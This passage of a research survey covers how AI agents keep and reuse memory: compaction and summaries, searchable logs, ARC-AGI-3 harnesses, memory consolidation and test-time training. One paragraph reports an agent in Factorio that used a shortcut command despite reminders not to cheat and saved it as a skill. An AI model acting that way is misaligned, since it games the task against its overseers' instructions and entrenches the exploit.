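GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost reasoning model, looked up lost facts when it could, which took about 31% more tokens on those steps. The short history used fewer tokens overall but cost about three to four times as much money. Providers charge less for text that a request repeats unchanged from the previous one, and dropping old turns leaves less text that qualifies for the lower rate.

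The fall to 7.5% only confirms that the software had removed the fact, since a model without it can only guess. The contrast with the lookup episodes is more informative, because the same shortened history didn't lower the success rate there. Claude Haiku 5.5, from a second provider, showed the same contrast. It scored 0% because it never chose an option once it had lost the fact, whereas Luna nearly always guessed, so the lower score doesn't mean that it remembered less than Luna.

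Lencevicius also added a sentence to the prompt inviting Luna to include in its reply anything it wanted to carry forward. This raised its score without lookups from 7.5% to 28.5%. Luna used the fact correctly whenever it was in its notes, but it was there in only 21.5% of episodes, so the difficulty was in knowing what to write down.

When the harness also replaced old turns with a summary, Luna succeeded in 43% of episodes where it had seen the fact directly and 92% of those where it had worked the fact out from clues. Perhaps a model is more likely to record a conclusion it has reached than a detail it has seen. Lencevicius had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive.

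### Taking the harness gap apart

The second experiment used Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public ARC-AGI-3 games. The Standard harness drops the oldest turns but invites the model to take notes. The Provider Adapter summarises old turns and replays earlier reasoning, but does not invite the model to take notes. Lencevicius added two intermediate settings.

| Game | Standard harness | Summaries and invitation to take notes | Summaries alone | Provider Adapter |
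|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 18.1 | 100 | 18.1 | 100 |
| SB26 | 5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| R11L | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| CD82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Average | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

The gap between the two official harnesses was 63 points. Summaries with the invitation recovered 86% of it without replayed reasoning. Summaries alone recovered 43%, and adding replayed reasoning recovered the other 57%. Replay may not contribute as much in other settings, because notes and replay seem to serve much the same purpose. A model that has written down its conclusions has less need for the reasoning behind them. No setting combined notes with replay, so we can't tell how much replay would add for a model that already takes notes.

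These percentages are also uncertain, because each setting had only one counted run per game. On FT09, an earlier run with summaries alone scored 71.4, but Lencevicius replaced it after raising the length limit for summaries. If the earlier run is used instead, summaries alone recover 65% of the gap and replay adds only 35%. Two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games where the gap was already known to be large.

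The evidence that summaries help is the most convincing. The model won SB26 with every setting that included summaries and scored 5.4 without them. The harness wrote a new summary about every six moves, or about 20 over the game, so repeated summarising evidently didn't destroy the information the model needed. A large role for summaries would also fit GPT-6 Astra's large gain from the adapter at the "none" reasoning setting.

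In ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games, the gap between the harnesses was larger on later levels. On the first two levels, the model completed 39 of the 47 levels it reached with the Standard harness and 47 of 50 with the adapter. From the fourth level on, it completed 15 of 26 with the Standard harness and 63 of 75 with the adapter. These figures mostly reflect how far the runs got, because a run ends at the first level the model fails. The larger gap would also be expected if a player loses more of what it has learned as a game goes on.

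### Why a summary has to lose something

Whoever writes a summary has to decide what to keep before knowing what the reader will need. *KVMem* (2026) explains why this can't always work. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H, and suppose that two different histories have the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

A model given only the summary can't distinguish H₁ from H₂. If a later question has a different answer after each history, the model can't reliably answer correctly in both cases.

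Such collisions are unavoidable once the history is long enough. *You don't need long context* gives the example of an agent that tosses a coin repeatedly and may later have to report the result of any one toss. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n tosses, but a summary of B bits can take only 2ᴮ forms, so when n is greater than B, at least two sequences must share a summary.

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) work out how long a summary has to be by treating compaction as a communication problem. Alice knows the history and sends Bob a single message, and Bob then receives a question about the history. The shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a chosen level is also the shortest summary that would do so for a model. Results already proved about such messages therefore apply to compaction.

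One of their examples is an agent that has listed the N outside packages a program uses, and may later have to say whether any given package is on the list. If each package has an identifying code of m bits, a summary that always gives the right answer needs at least

log₂ C(2^m, N) ≥ N(m − log₂ N) bits

where C(2^m, N) here stands for the number of ways to choose N packages out of all the possible ones. For 1,000 packages with 64-bit codes, this is about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for the list itself. A summary can save hardly anything without risking an error.

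Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that the only later questions would be whether a particular address was on the list. It produced summaries of about 1,800 characters that described the list in general terms. Answering from these summaries, the model was wrong 50.5% to 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context window, it was wrong 2% of the time. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size as the summaries, so the service made more errors than are theoretically unavoidable at that size. The summaries would also have had to be much longer for the model to do well.

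The theory describes the worst case, in which the history has no pattern and the later question could be about any part of it. An ARC-AGI-3 game is easier to summarize, at least once the player has worked out the rules, because a few rules and the current screen can replace hundreds of old screens. This is probably why summaries worked so well on some of the games. Before the player knows the rules, it is much harder to tell which details matter.

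Besides losing facts, a summary can apparently leave an agent unsure how far it has got, even when the most recent turns would have made this clear. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) examines what agents do just before the end of a task. They ended the task in 44.6% of samples when given a summary of about 2,000 tokens, 66.6% when given the full history, and 77.2% when given the most recent turns, limited to the same number of tokens as the summary.

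### Keeping everything and searching it

These limits apply to a model that has only the summary. If the harness also keeps the original history, the model can wait until it has a question and then decide what to read. Summarising the whole history again for each question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take more than 26 minutes. A short program can search the same history much more cheaply.

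In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness around this idea. After every action, the software logs the action, the resulting screen, the level and score, and the model's brief plan to a file. It leaves nothing out, so nobody has to judge in advance what will matter. The model searches the log with ordinary programming tools, for example to find every action that changed the score. Some logs grew to 320,000 lines, but the model read only a small part at a time.

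The researchers compared the coding agent with the log to the same agent without it. The agent without the log still had substantial memory, since it had a context window of about 250,000 tokens and files for notes, as well as Python. Over the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game, the log raised scores by an average of 18.0 percentage points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5's score, for example, rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

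The model's own notes contributed little once it had the log. When the harness deleted all the model's other files after every turn, GPT-5.5's score hardly changed (40.7%). Without the log, the same deletion lowered its score from 24.0% to 19.9%. The agent with the log also did no worse with a smaller context window. It scored 44.3% when the harness began compacting at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, while the agent without the log got worse.

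The log was of little use without good ways to search it, as a series of tests with GPT-5.5 shows.

| Tools available, in addition to the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Also searching for text | 27.2% |
| Also running Python | 38.3% |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2% |

When the model could only read the log, it did no better than the agent with all the tools and no log. Python made the largest difference, but memory doesn't explain all of that gain, because a model can also use Python to plan. In m0r0, a maze in which the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulation of the game and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five attempts, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. The agent without the log could also run Python, so planning ability alone doesn't explain the difference.

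The log helped most in games where the current screen doesn't show everything that matters. In g50t, for example, the player can rewind time to create "ghosts" that repeat its earlier paths, and has to plan around their movements. The log helped little in SB26 and CD82, where the screen largely shows how the puzzle works. Yet these are two of the games in which Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly with the Standard harness. GPT-5.5 without the log could still keep its conclusions in notes and in a long context, which may have been enough for these games. The models and harnesses differ too much to be sure, but the comparison suggests that some games require a record of what happened, while others require only a record of the player's conclusions.

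Fox and colleagues also tested the log over repeated attempts at NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. Each agent played five episodes from the same random seed, and agents with the log could use it to consult their earlier episodes. The score estimates how often human players who got as far as the agent went on to win. The log made only a modest difference in the first episode. After five episodes, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The best score of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it.

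A best score can't fall with more attempts, so the comparison with the other agent matters more than the rise itself. That comparison is good evidence that a complete record helps a model learn from its earlier failures without any change to its weights. But every episode used the same seed, so some of the gain may come from remembering that one dungeon. The experiment doesn't show whether the lessons would help in a different one.

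### Whether the record has to become a simulator

An agent can use its record to test its theory of a game. In May, Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, described an agent that writes its theory as a program, simplifies the program repeatedly, and checks it against everything that has happened so far. Like the world models that LeCun proposes, the program predicts each new state from the last one and the action taken. It also draws a screen R(s_t) for the state s_t after t actions. It passes the check if every settled screen it draws is identical to the recorded one, o_t:

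R(s_t) = o_t for every recorded t

A program that fails must be wrong about something. One that passes may still be wrong about situations the player hasn't met.

The agent combined several mechanisms, so its success didn't show which of them mattered. In July, Rodionov tested them in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (2026) by adding them one at a time. The simplest agent only had to keep a written description of how the game worked. The second also had to maintain a program, the third had to simplify that program regularly as well, and the fourth had to do all of this and check the program against the record.

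| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | With a program | With simplification | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

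The last two rows come from a later test with an updated harness. Agents that checked against the record scored best every time, although they also received ready-made templates, which may have helped. They used about two to three times as many tokens as the simplest agent. Maintaining a program without checking it made GPT-5.5 do worse, perhaps because it took effort away from playing. A better model or more reasoning usually made more difference than any of these requirements.

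At the highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 public levels with only a written description, and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov concludes that the three mechanisms aren't necessary for solving the public games efficiently. This is evidence that a system doesn't need a separate simulator to act well in an unfamiliar world. It may still need a world model, because a written description of the rules is also a world model if the agent can predict from it. All the agents could also run Python, and the simplest one could write small programs and throw them away.

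Each agent played each game only once, and a single run can go badly wrong. GPT-5.5 with checking scored 4.8% on R11L at extra high effort, while the simplest agent scored 90.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so its training data may have included some of them. Familiarity can't fully explain its success, though, because OpenAI's two memory settings had raised the same model to only 38.3% on the same games. Being able to work with files and code between moves probably accounts for much of the difference.

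### The rise from 30% to 95.5%

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) reports the largest gain from a harness, which raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 95.5%. The harness compacts long conversations but keeps the complete history on disk, where the model can search it with Python. The model can also keep variables in a running Python session, save facts and reusable programs, and start copies of itself to work on parts of a problem.

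The 95.5% seems reliable as a score on the public games. Prime Intellect, which built the harness, says in its announcement, *Prime Agent*, that the score comes from Claude Opus 5, which scored 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.5% in three runs. The 30% is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the harness because it is almost certainly Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, which ARC Prize measured on the harder semi-private games. Karten and colleagues also ran the model in its developer's harness, but it scored below the published figure, so they used the published one. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their harness.

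The harness provides many things at once, so even a fair comparison wouldn't show which of them was responsible. Its instructions for the games also came from PRO-LONG. On other long tasks, the harness made much less difference to Opus 5. With it, the model scored 80.4% on one test of reading long documents and 74.4% on another, compared with 79.0% and 74.6% in Claude Code. The text stays available throughout these tests, whereas a player in a game has to find out the rules and remember them.

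Saved experience can also preserve bad habits. One agent playing Factorio, a game about building factories, discovered a command that put materials directly into its machines. It used the command despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved it as a skill for later use.

### What a system has to carry forward

The length of a history is a poor predictor of how much a system needs to remember. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) follows agents through several rounds of compaction, in which their history is summarised. The history grew in both search and programming tasks, but performance fell in search and rose in programming. This is likely because a programming agent's progress remains in the files. If it forgets how it fixed a bug, it can still open the file and find the corrected code, while a search agent that forgets which leads it ruled out may have no other record of them.

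Forgetting work that is still visible mostly slows an agent down. In *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to use a computer terminal, a faulty setting made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail. The agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average task took 30 turns instead of 22.

In an unfamiliar problem, the most important information is often something the model has worked out, such as what a key does or why an earlier plan failed. If the screen doesn't show it, the system has to keep either the conclusion or the observations that led to it. Notes, summaries and replayed reasoning keep the conclusion, while a complete log keeps the observations so the model can work the conclusion out again. A short note may be enough for a rule the model already understands, but a searchable log is safer for details the model may not recognise as important when they first appear.

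## Learning kept in notes, files and long contexts

The agents that kept a complete log in NetHack were returning to a dungeon they had already played. Using what was learned on one task to do better on a different one is harder, because the system has to separate what will still be true from what was true only of the last task.

### What survives a change of level

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, October 2026) studies this kind of learning by reading an agent's files. The agent's weights are frozen, and it uses the same kind of searchable log as PRO-LONG. Between calls to the model, it keeps only that log and the Python scripts and text notes it has written, so anything it has learned must be in these files, where a researcher can find it.

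Each new level of an ARC-AGI-3 game keeps the controls but changes the layout, the objects and often the goal, so the researchers treat it as a new task. They ran the agent seven times on the 25 public games, once with Claude Opus 4.7, three times with Opus 5 and three times with a small Qwen model. The runs cleared between 34 and 183 of the 183 levels. The researchers matched each of 4,786 scripts to the level where the agent wrote it, and followed the scripts across 689 level changes.

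The agents hardly ever ran an old script on a new level. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but the called script came from an earlier level in only 33 cases. Most of the old scripts wouldn't have worked on a new level. Of the 273 scripts that others called, 229 had five or more fixed numbers in the code that runs as soon as the script loads. In the game sp80, for example, the simulator for level 5 starts by setting the board to 19 rows and 19 columns. Level 6 has a different board, so the simulator would start with the wrong one.

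The agents abandoned 74% of the 2,319 scripts they had written before a change of level, and rewrote most of the rest. When they rewrote a script, they tended to keep the general rules. For example, when an agent reached level 6 of the game su15, it kept five functions that described how the game works from its level 5 simulator. It replaced the four that described the player's disc, the pieces on the board, the units that chase the player and the winning condition.

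An agent that abandons a script can therefore still work out again from the log what it had learned. Even the run that cleared every level abandoned 74% of its scripts. The Qwen runs abandoned 84% to 100% and cleared at most 42 levels, and only the Opus 5 runs carried any script or function unchanged into a later level. But the runs also differed in their models and prompts, so we can't tell whether reusing code helped. The agents didn't build up the library of reusable programs that some memory systems rely on.

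The agents added to their notes but never removed anything. In the game wa30, an agent noted that the player occupies two cells, wrongly corrected this to one, and 80 actions later changed it back. Both versions stayed in the file, and neither was marked as withdrawn. This did little harm because the agent could check the log.

### A fixed value on the wrong level

Wu and colleagues found that the most costly errors came from beliefs that were true on one level and false on the next. The clearest case is m0r0, the two-block maze, where the horizontal controls are mirrored. The key that brings the blocks together on level 4 does the opposite on level 5, and the direction flips again on level 6. A program that predicts the effect of a key has the form

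s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, p)

where s_t is the position of the blocks, a_t the key and p the direction, say +1 or −1. The rule f holds throughout the game, but p changes from level to level. All three Opus 5 runs worked out the direction on level 4, stored it as a fixed value and carried it into level 5, where it was wrong. Checking the program against the log of level 4 couldn't expose the mistake, because on that level the value was right.

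One run corrected the direction for level 5, reused it on level 6 and was wrong again. The other two made the direction a parameter that the agent had to supply before the program would run. On level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. Requiring the parameter preserved the lesson that the agent has to find the direction again on each level, which is more general than either direction. None of the agents wrote this lesson in its notes, which stated the direction for each level as a fact.

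The run that kept editing the value still had the highest score of the seven, 99.95%, so a strong model evidently recovers from such errors quickly. A weaker model may not notice that a value can vary. In the game tu93, a Qwen run's simulator for level 2 took step length as a parameter, but its rewrite for level 3 fixed the length at two cells.

The study shows how lessons carry over between related tasks, but not whether they carry over from one game to another. Each change of level was within a single game, and the agent couldn't see the files it had written for other games.

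### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

These agents could safely discard scripts because the harness kept the evidence. Many memory systems instead rely on consolidation, in which a model draws a general lesson from each task and merges it with the lessons it already has. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) reported that this often makes the memory worse.

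In one experiment, GPT-5.4 was given 19 ARC-style puzzles that it had already solved without any memory. It received them one at a time with correct solutions, and updated a written set of lessons after each. After ten rounds, with the lessons in its prompt, it solved only ten of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved nearly all of the puzzles.

The starting score of 100% probably exaggerates the damage, since the researchers chose these 19 puzzles because the model had solved them. On a wider set of 33 puzzles that it could usually solve, the model averaged only 58.5% without memory, which suggests that its perfect score on the 19 was partly luck. Its accuracy on the 33 fell to 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. A loss of 20 points is still a poor result for a memory built from correct answers to the same puzzles.

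Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the lessons helped with new puzzles of the same types. They varied what GPT-5.4 could do to its memory over 400 updates.

| What the model had in memory | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons it could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons it could only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons it could add or delete, but not edit | 64.0% |
| Lessons it could only add to, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
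| The original worked solutions | 76.6% |

Rewriting the lessons caused much of the decline. The model also wrote worse new lessons when it could see its old ones, presumably because it repeated its earlier mistakes. Accuracy was lower with even the best set of lessons than with the solutions they came from, so the model lost something useful the first time it summarised them. Written memory can still help, as the last row shows. A frozen model nearly doubled its accuracy on puzzles it hadn't seen just by keeping worked examples of similar ones.

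Faulty lessons typically omit the conditions under which they apply. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere interfered with tasks in which the agent had to clean the object first. In a simulated online shop, one stored routine kept the agent clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and the agent's success rate rose when the researchers deleted the routine.

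Prompt length is an unlikely explanation. The researchers padded the prompt with irrelevant puzzles, and lengthening it from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 2.2 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by only 3.6. But they didn't test a short prompt in this control. GPT-5.4 scored 28.2% with 99,000 tokens of padding, well below its 38.6% with no memory, so the initial padding may do more harm than the padding added later.

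Stronger models had some of the same trouble when they had full control of their memory. On 50 puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, 80% at its best and 68% after 400 updates. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then to 48%. Some decline from a peak is expected, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its starting score, but it ended five puzzles below that score. Sonnet 5 still did better than it had without memory.

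Despite these results, models may still be able to learn to consolidate well. The proposed reward, based on how well later copies do with a model's notes, would train this skill, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test anything like it. They optimised only the prompt, which raised accuracy on the 19 puzzles from 47.9% to 66.3%. The optimised prompt included an instruction to treat lessons as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

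### Memory systems compared with a full history

If lessons lose information, the obvious alternative is to keep everything in the context window. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared this with several memory systems. Their benchmark, CL-Bench, has six tasks, each a series of 12 to 120 related problems:

- fixing bugs in two codebases
- answering questions about an unfamiliar database
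- working out which radio channels are in use
- estimating survival rates for a fictional disease
- playing poker against opponents with fixed weaknesses
- forecasting sales for a furniture company

Each task has a hidden structure that a system can discover from experience but couldn't have learned in training. In the database task, the system answers 40 questions. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and it scores more for a correct answer if it uses fewer queries. It has to discover, for example, that the database stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, some tables and columns change, so part of what the system has learned is out of date.

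To separate learning from ability, the researchers also run each system with its memory wiped after every problem. If r₁ is its average score with memory, r₀ its average without and r_max the highest possible, its gain is

g = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

A system that scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. The table gives the average gain over the six tasks.

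| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Coding agent that compacts its history (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% | – |
| Notepad that the model keeps up to date | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | – | 20.2% | – |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | – | 8.6% | – |

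The full history scored higher than the notepad with two of the three models. With GPT-5.4 it also clearly beat ACE, which cost $63 per run compared with $18 for the full history. Mem0 is slightly ahead of the full history in the revised scores on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. Many of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty, which is about nine points either way for GPT-5.4 with its full history. The results are fairly good evidence that elaborate memory systems offer no reliable advantage on series of this length. They are weaker evidence about months of work, which might not fit in a context window, and about the models of late 2026, since the leaderboard includes none newer than Claude Opus 4.7.

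Memory could also make a system much worse. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) across 120 hands of poker when it started each hand with no memory, and 115 when it kept a notepad.

The most relevant measure of transfer is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, such as when a new poker opponent sits down, because only older experience can help at that point. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on these problems, so nearly all of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained the most on them, although its overall gain was lower than with a full history. Writing notes may force a model to pick out general lessons but also slow its adaptation to new conditions.

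An agent can also fail to use the right information when it has it in memory. In the survival task, each medical study records different variables, but the system always has to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. By the fifteenth study, one agent had seen data in earlier studies on variables that the current one lacked. It still decided that the 28 groups defined by those variables "don't apply here" and gave them all the same estimate.

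### Whether lessons help with different tasks

Lessons from one task can transfer to others in the same environment. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small frozen model, Qwen3.5-9B, a series of tasks in each of four environments, such as one code repository or one set of apps. They scored it on its first attempts at each task, before it could learn anything from that task. Adding records of its earlier successes to the context window raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% and reduced the time it spent looking up how the environment worked.

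But it also learned to skip steps it still needed. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted its code without first running a query to test it. A database's structure stays the same from one question to the next, but each new answer needs its own test. As with the direction in m0r0, the model acted as if it already knew something it had to work out again.

*STRATA* (2026) reports a more extreme case of negative transfer, where experience makes a system perform worse. An agent in a simulated laboratory retrieved a stored procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal. It followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. Because an agent can carry out a detailed procedure directly, the procedure helps when it fits the task and does harm when it doesn't. General advice is safer but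 helps less. Adding explicit warnings about opposite goals raised the average score in the laboratory from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

Evidence of transfer between less similar tasks is weaker. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had five agents build predictive models for a series of related datasets, usually with 30 minutes for each. Agents that kept their conversation and files found good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they led agents that started afresh by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the end, the lead had shrunk to about one point, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 got clearly better final results than it did when starting afresh.

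In another test, Qin and colleagues started every agent afresh on each dataset but gave some agents short written lessons from earlier experiments, either in the same series of forecasting tasks or in an unrelated series. Relevant lessons improved the first solution for three of the four models. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, however, unrelated lessons improved the final result about as much as relevant ones. The unrelated lessons may have contained good general advice about running experiments, which would be useful transfer, or any such text may make a model work more carefully. The effect may also be chance, because the researchers ran most comparisons only once.

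*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) is more encouraging. An agent did moderately better with notes from a different user, whose tasks came from other domains, than with no notes. When the agent could keep updating those notes, it did only about as well as one that had built its own from scratch.

### Whether this is continual learning

Some people would say that none of these systems shows continual learning, because the model itself does not improve. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a guide for developers, focuses on systems that update their weights, and notes that stored information can improve a model's behaviour without showing that weight updates preserve what it learned. On this view, a better file of notes changes only the model's prompt, and without the file the model performs no better than it did at the start.

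One reply is that people use the whole system, including its notes and files, and that system does improve. If it needed three queries to answer a question about a database last week and needs one today, it has learned something about the database, wherever it stores that knowledge. Deleting the file would undo the improvement, but that matters little, because restoring an earlier copy of the weights would undo training in the same way.

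The reply seems right if the term covers any lasting improvement from experience. But the objection still counts against the stronger claim that written memory makes a system better at learning. Most of the measured gains come from knowing a particular codebase, database or game. That familiarity is valuable in a job, but it isn't the same as getting better at unfamiliar problems.

Researchers could test this directly with the ARC-AGI-3 games. An agent would play 20 of them, keep its notes, and then play new ones. Two copies of the agent would play the same new games, one with no notes and the other with notes from unrelated work. If the original agent needed fewer actions than both copies, it would have learned something about how to approach an unfamiliar game, with no change to its weights.

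## Learning written into the weights

In the notation p_θ(y | C), an agent's notes change C and training changes θ. Notes help only as far as the network's existing training lets it use them. For example, the network that predicts coin flips by counting heads would gain nothing from a longer record of a coin that strictly alternates. Further training on such coins would help, because it would change what the network computes from the record.

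Storing learning in the weights also has more practical advantages. A model has to reread notes every time it needs them, and some skills, such as an editor's sense of timing, are hard to write down. Training can also organise separate facts so that later questions take less work to answer, as it did in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' transformer.

### Why new training damages old skills

The main hazard is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network has already learned. Suppose a network with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. It is then trained on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. The second weight has no effect on the answer for this input, so training leaves it at 1 and raises w₁ to 3. The old input now gives 4. The network could have stored both facts with weights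 of 3 and −1, but it lost the first because the new training measured only the error on the second.

The same thing happens in large networks, where most weights contribute to many skills. If a small training step of size η reduces the loss L_B on a new task, the loss L_A on an old one changes by approximately

−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the old loss goes up.

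Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but this takes a lot of compute when the original data ran to trillions of tokens. They can also penalise the model for departing from its earlier answers, or restrict the update to a small set of weights. The last method can still fail, because, as *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) points out, even lightweight updates often lead to catastrophic forgetting when a developer applies one after another.

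### Training on one puzzle at a time

Test-time training avoids the problem by restoring the system's original weights after it has trained briefly on a task and answered it. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied this method to the ARC puzzles in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*.

An ARC puzzle comes with only a few solved examples, so the method first has to turn them into training data:

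1. Hold out each example in turn. A puzzle with three examples gives three practice puzzles, each with two examples to learn from and a third whose answer the system already knows.
2. Transform each practice puzzle, for instance by rotating it, reflecting it or swapping its colours. Rotations and reflections give eight versions of a grid, so three practice puzzles become 24 before any change of colour.
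3. Train a small set of extra weights on these puzzles.
4. Answer several transformed versions of the real puzzle, reverse the transformation on each answer, and let the answers vote.

The same transformation has to apply to every grid in a practice puzzle. If blocks fall to the bottom in the original, they fall to the same side in all the rotated examples, so the puzzle still has a consistent rule. Voting works because a model that has found the rule should give the same answer to every rotated version once the rotation is undone, while wrong answers are more likely to vary.

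The extra weights are what The Decoder calls "Low-Rank Adapters", or LoRA. The system leaves a weight matrix W as it is and uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With B only 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the two together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. Writing (x_i, y_i) for the i-th solved example and g for a transformation, the training minimises

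−Σ_g Σ_i log P(g(y_i) | g(x_i), g(the other examples))

and changes only A and B.

This training gives the model feedback but no new information about the puzzle, since all the examples were already in its context window. When the model answers a held-out example incorrectly, the error changes its weights. A frozen model that misreads an example may never correct the mistake. Accuracy was up to six times that of fine-tuned models without this training. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1's public validation set, and 61.9% when the researchers combined it with a system that writes programs.

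This is good evidence that changing the weights helps a fairly small model with unfamiliar rules. But the system discards what it learned after every puzzle, so it isn't learning continually and would do no better on the hundredth puzzle than on the first.

### The winning scores from 2024 to 2026

A team called the ARChitects used a similar method in the 2024 ARC Prize competition. Their model trained on each puzzle's examples, generated candidate answers, and ranked them by the probability it gave each one across several rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle. It scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the best earlier result was 33%.

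ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for such systems. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC won the 2025 competition with a score of 24.03%. It followed the ARChitects' design, using a model of at most 4 billion weights and training a new LoRA adapter for each puzzle. The developers had already trained the model on 3.26 million samples, many of them variations on the same puzzles, so the system did only part of its learning at test time.

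In 2026 the winning score rose from 24% to 91.25%. Faisal reports that four teams passed the competition's 85% threshold, led by Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model. The systems had to run without internet access, so they couldn't call a large commercial model. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". That description would fit both a system that retrains itself on every puzzle and one that keeps its weights fixed while it writes, tests and revises programs, so the higher score is not in itself evidence for weight updates.

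Results from another 2026 entrant suggest that a strong enough model can do without them. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) compared several open models within the competition's limits, which allow 12 hours on four modest graphics processors for 240 hidden puzzles. The scores come from the semi-private half of those puzzles.

| Model | Retrains on each puzzle | Score |
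|---|---|---|
| NVARC's released model, 4 billion weights | Yes | 28.96% |
| The same model with further training beforehand and better scheduling | Yes | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion weights | No | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, originally 125 billion weights | No | 56.67% |

The two Qwen models reason at length in a chain of thought and write Python programs, which the software checks against the solved examples. Like retraining, this uses the known answers as feedback, but to reject bad programs instead of changing weights. On the same hardware, Nguyen and Trinh got better results from a bigger model with fixed weights than from a small one that retrained. Because the models differ so much in size, the comparison doesn't show what retraining would have added to the larger ones.

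They also tried to teach the small model more in advance by generating 95,993 practice puzzles from 12,000 rules, after checking that no two rules behaved alike on a set of test grids. Training on these puzzles did not raise the model's average score on the hidden puzzles, whereas training on 1,920 real puzzles did. The artificial puzzles had larger grids and always used six colours, so the model may have learned their rules in a form that didn't carry over to ordinary ARC puzzles. Training on many different rules evidently isn't enough to make the skill transfer.

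A system can solve nearly all of these puzzles without updating its weights on them. The clearest evidence is GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from outside the competition that runs with fixed weights, like other commercial models. Alberto reports that it passed 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Test-time training may still be a cheap way to improve a small model's results, since ARC Prize put the cost of the winning 2025 system at $0.20 per puzzle.

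### Updates that are meant to last

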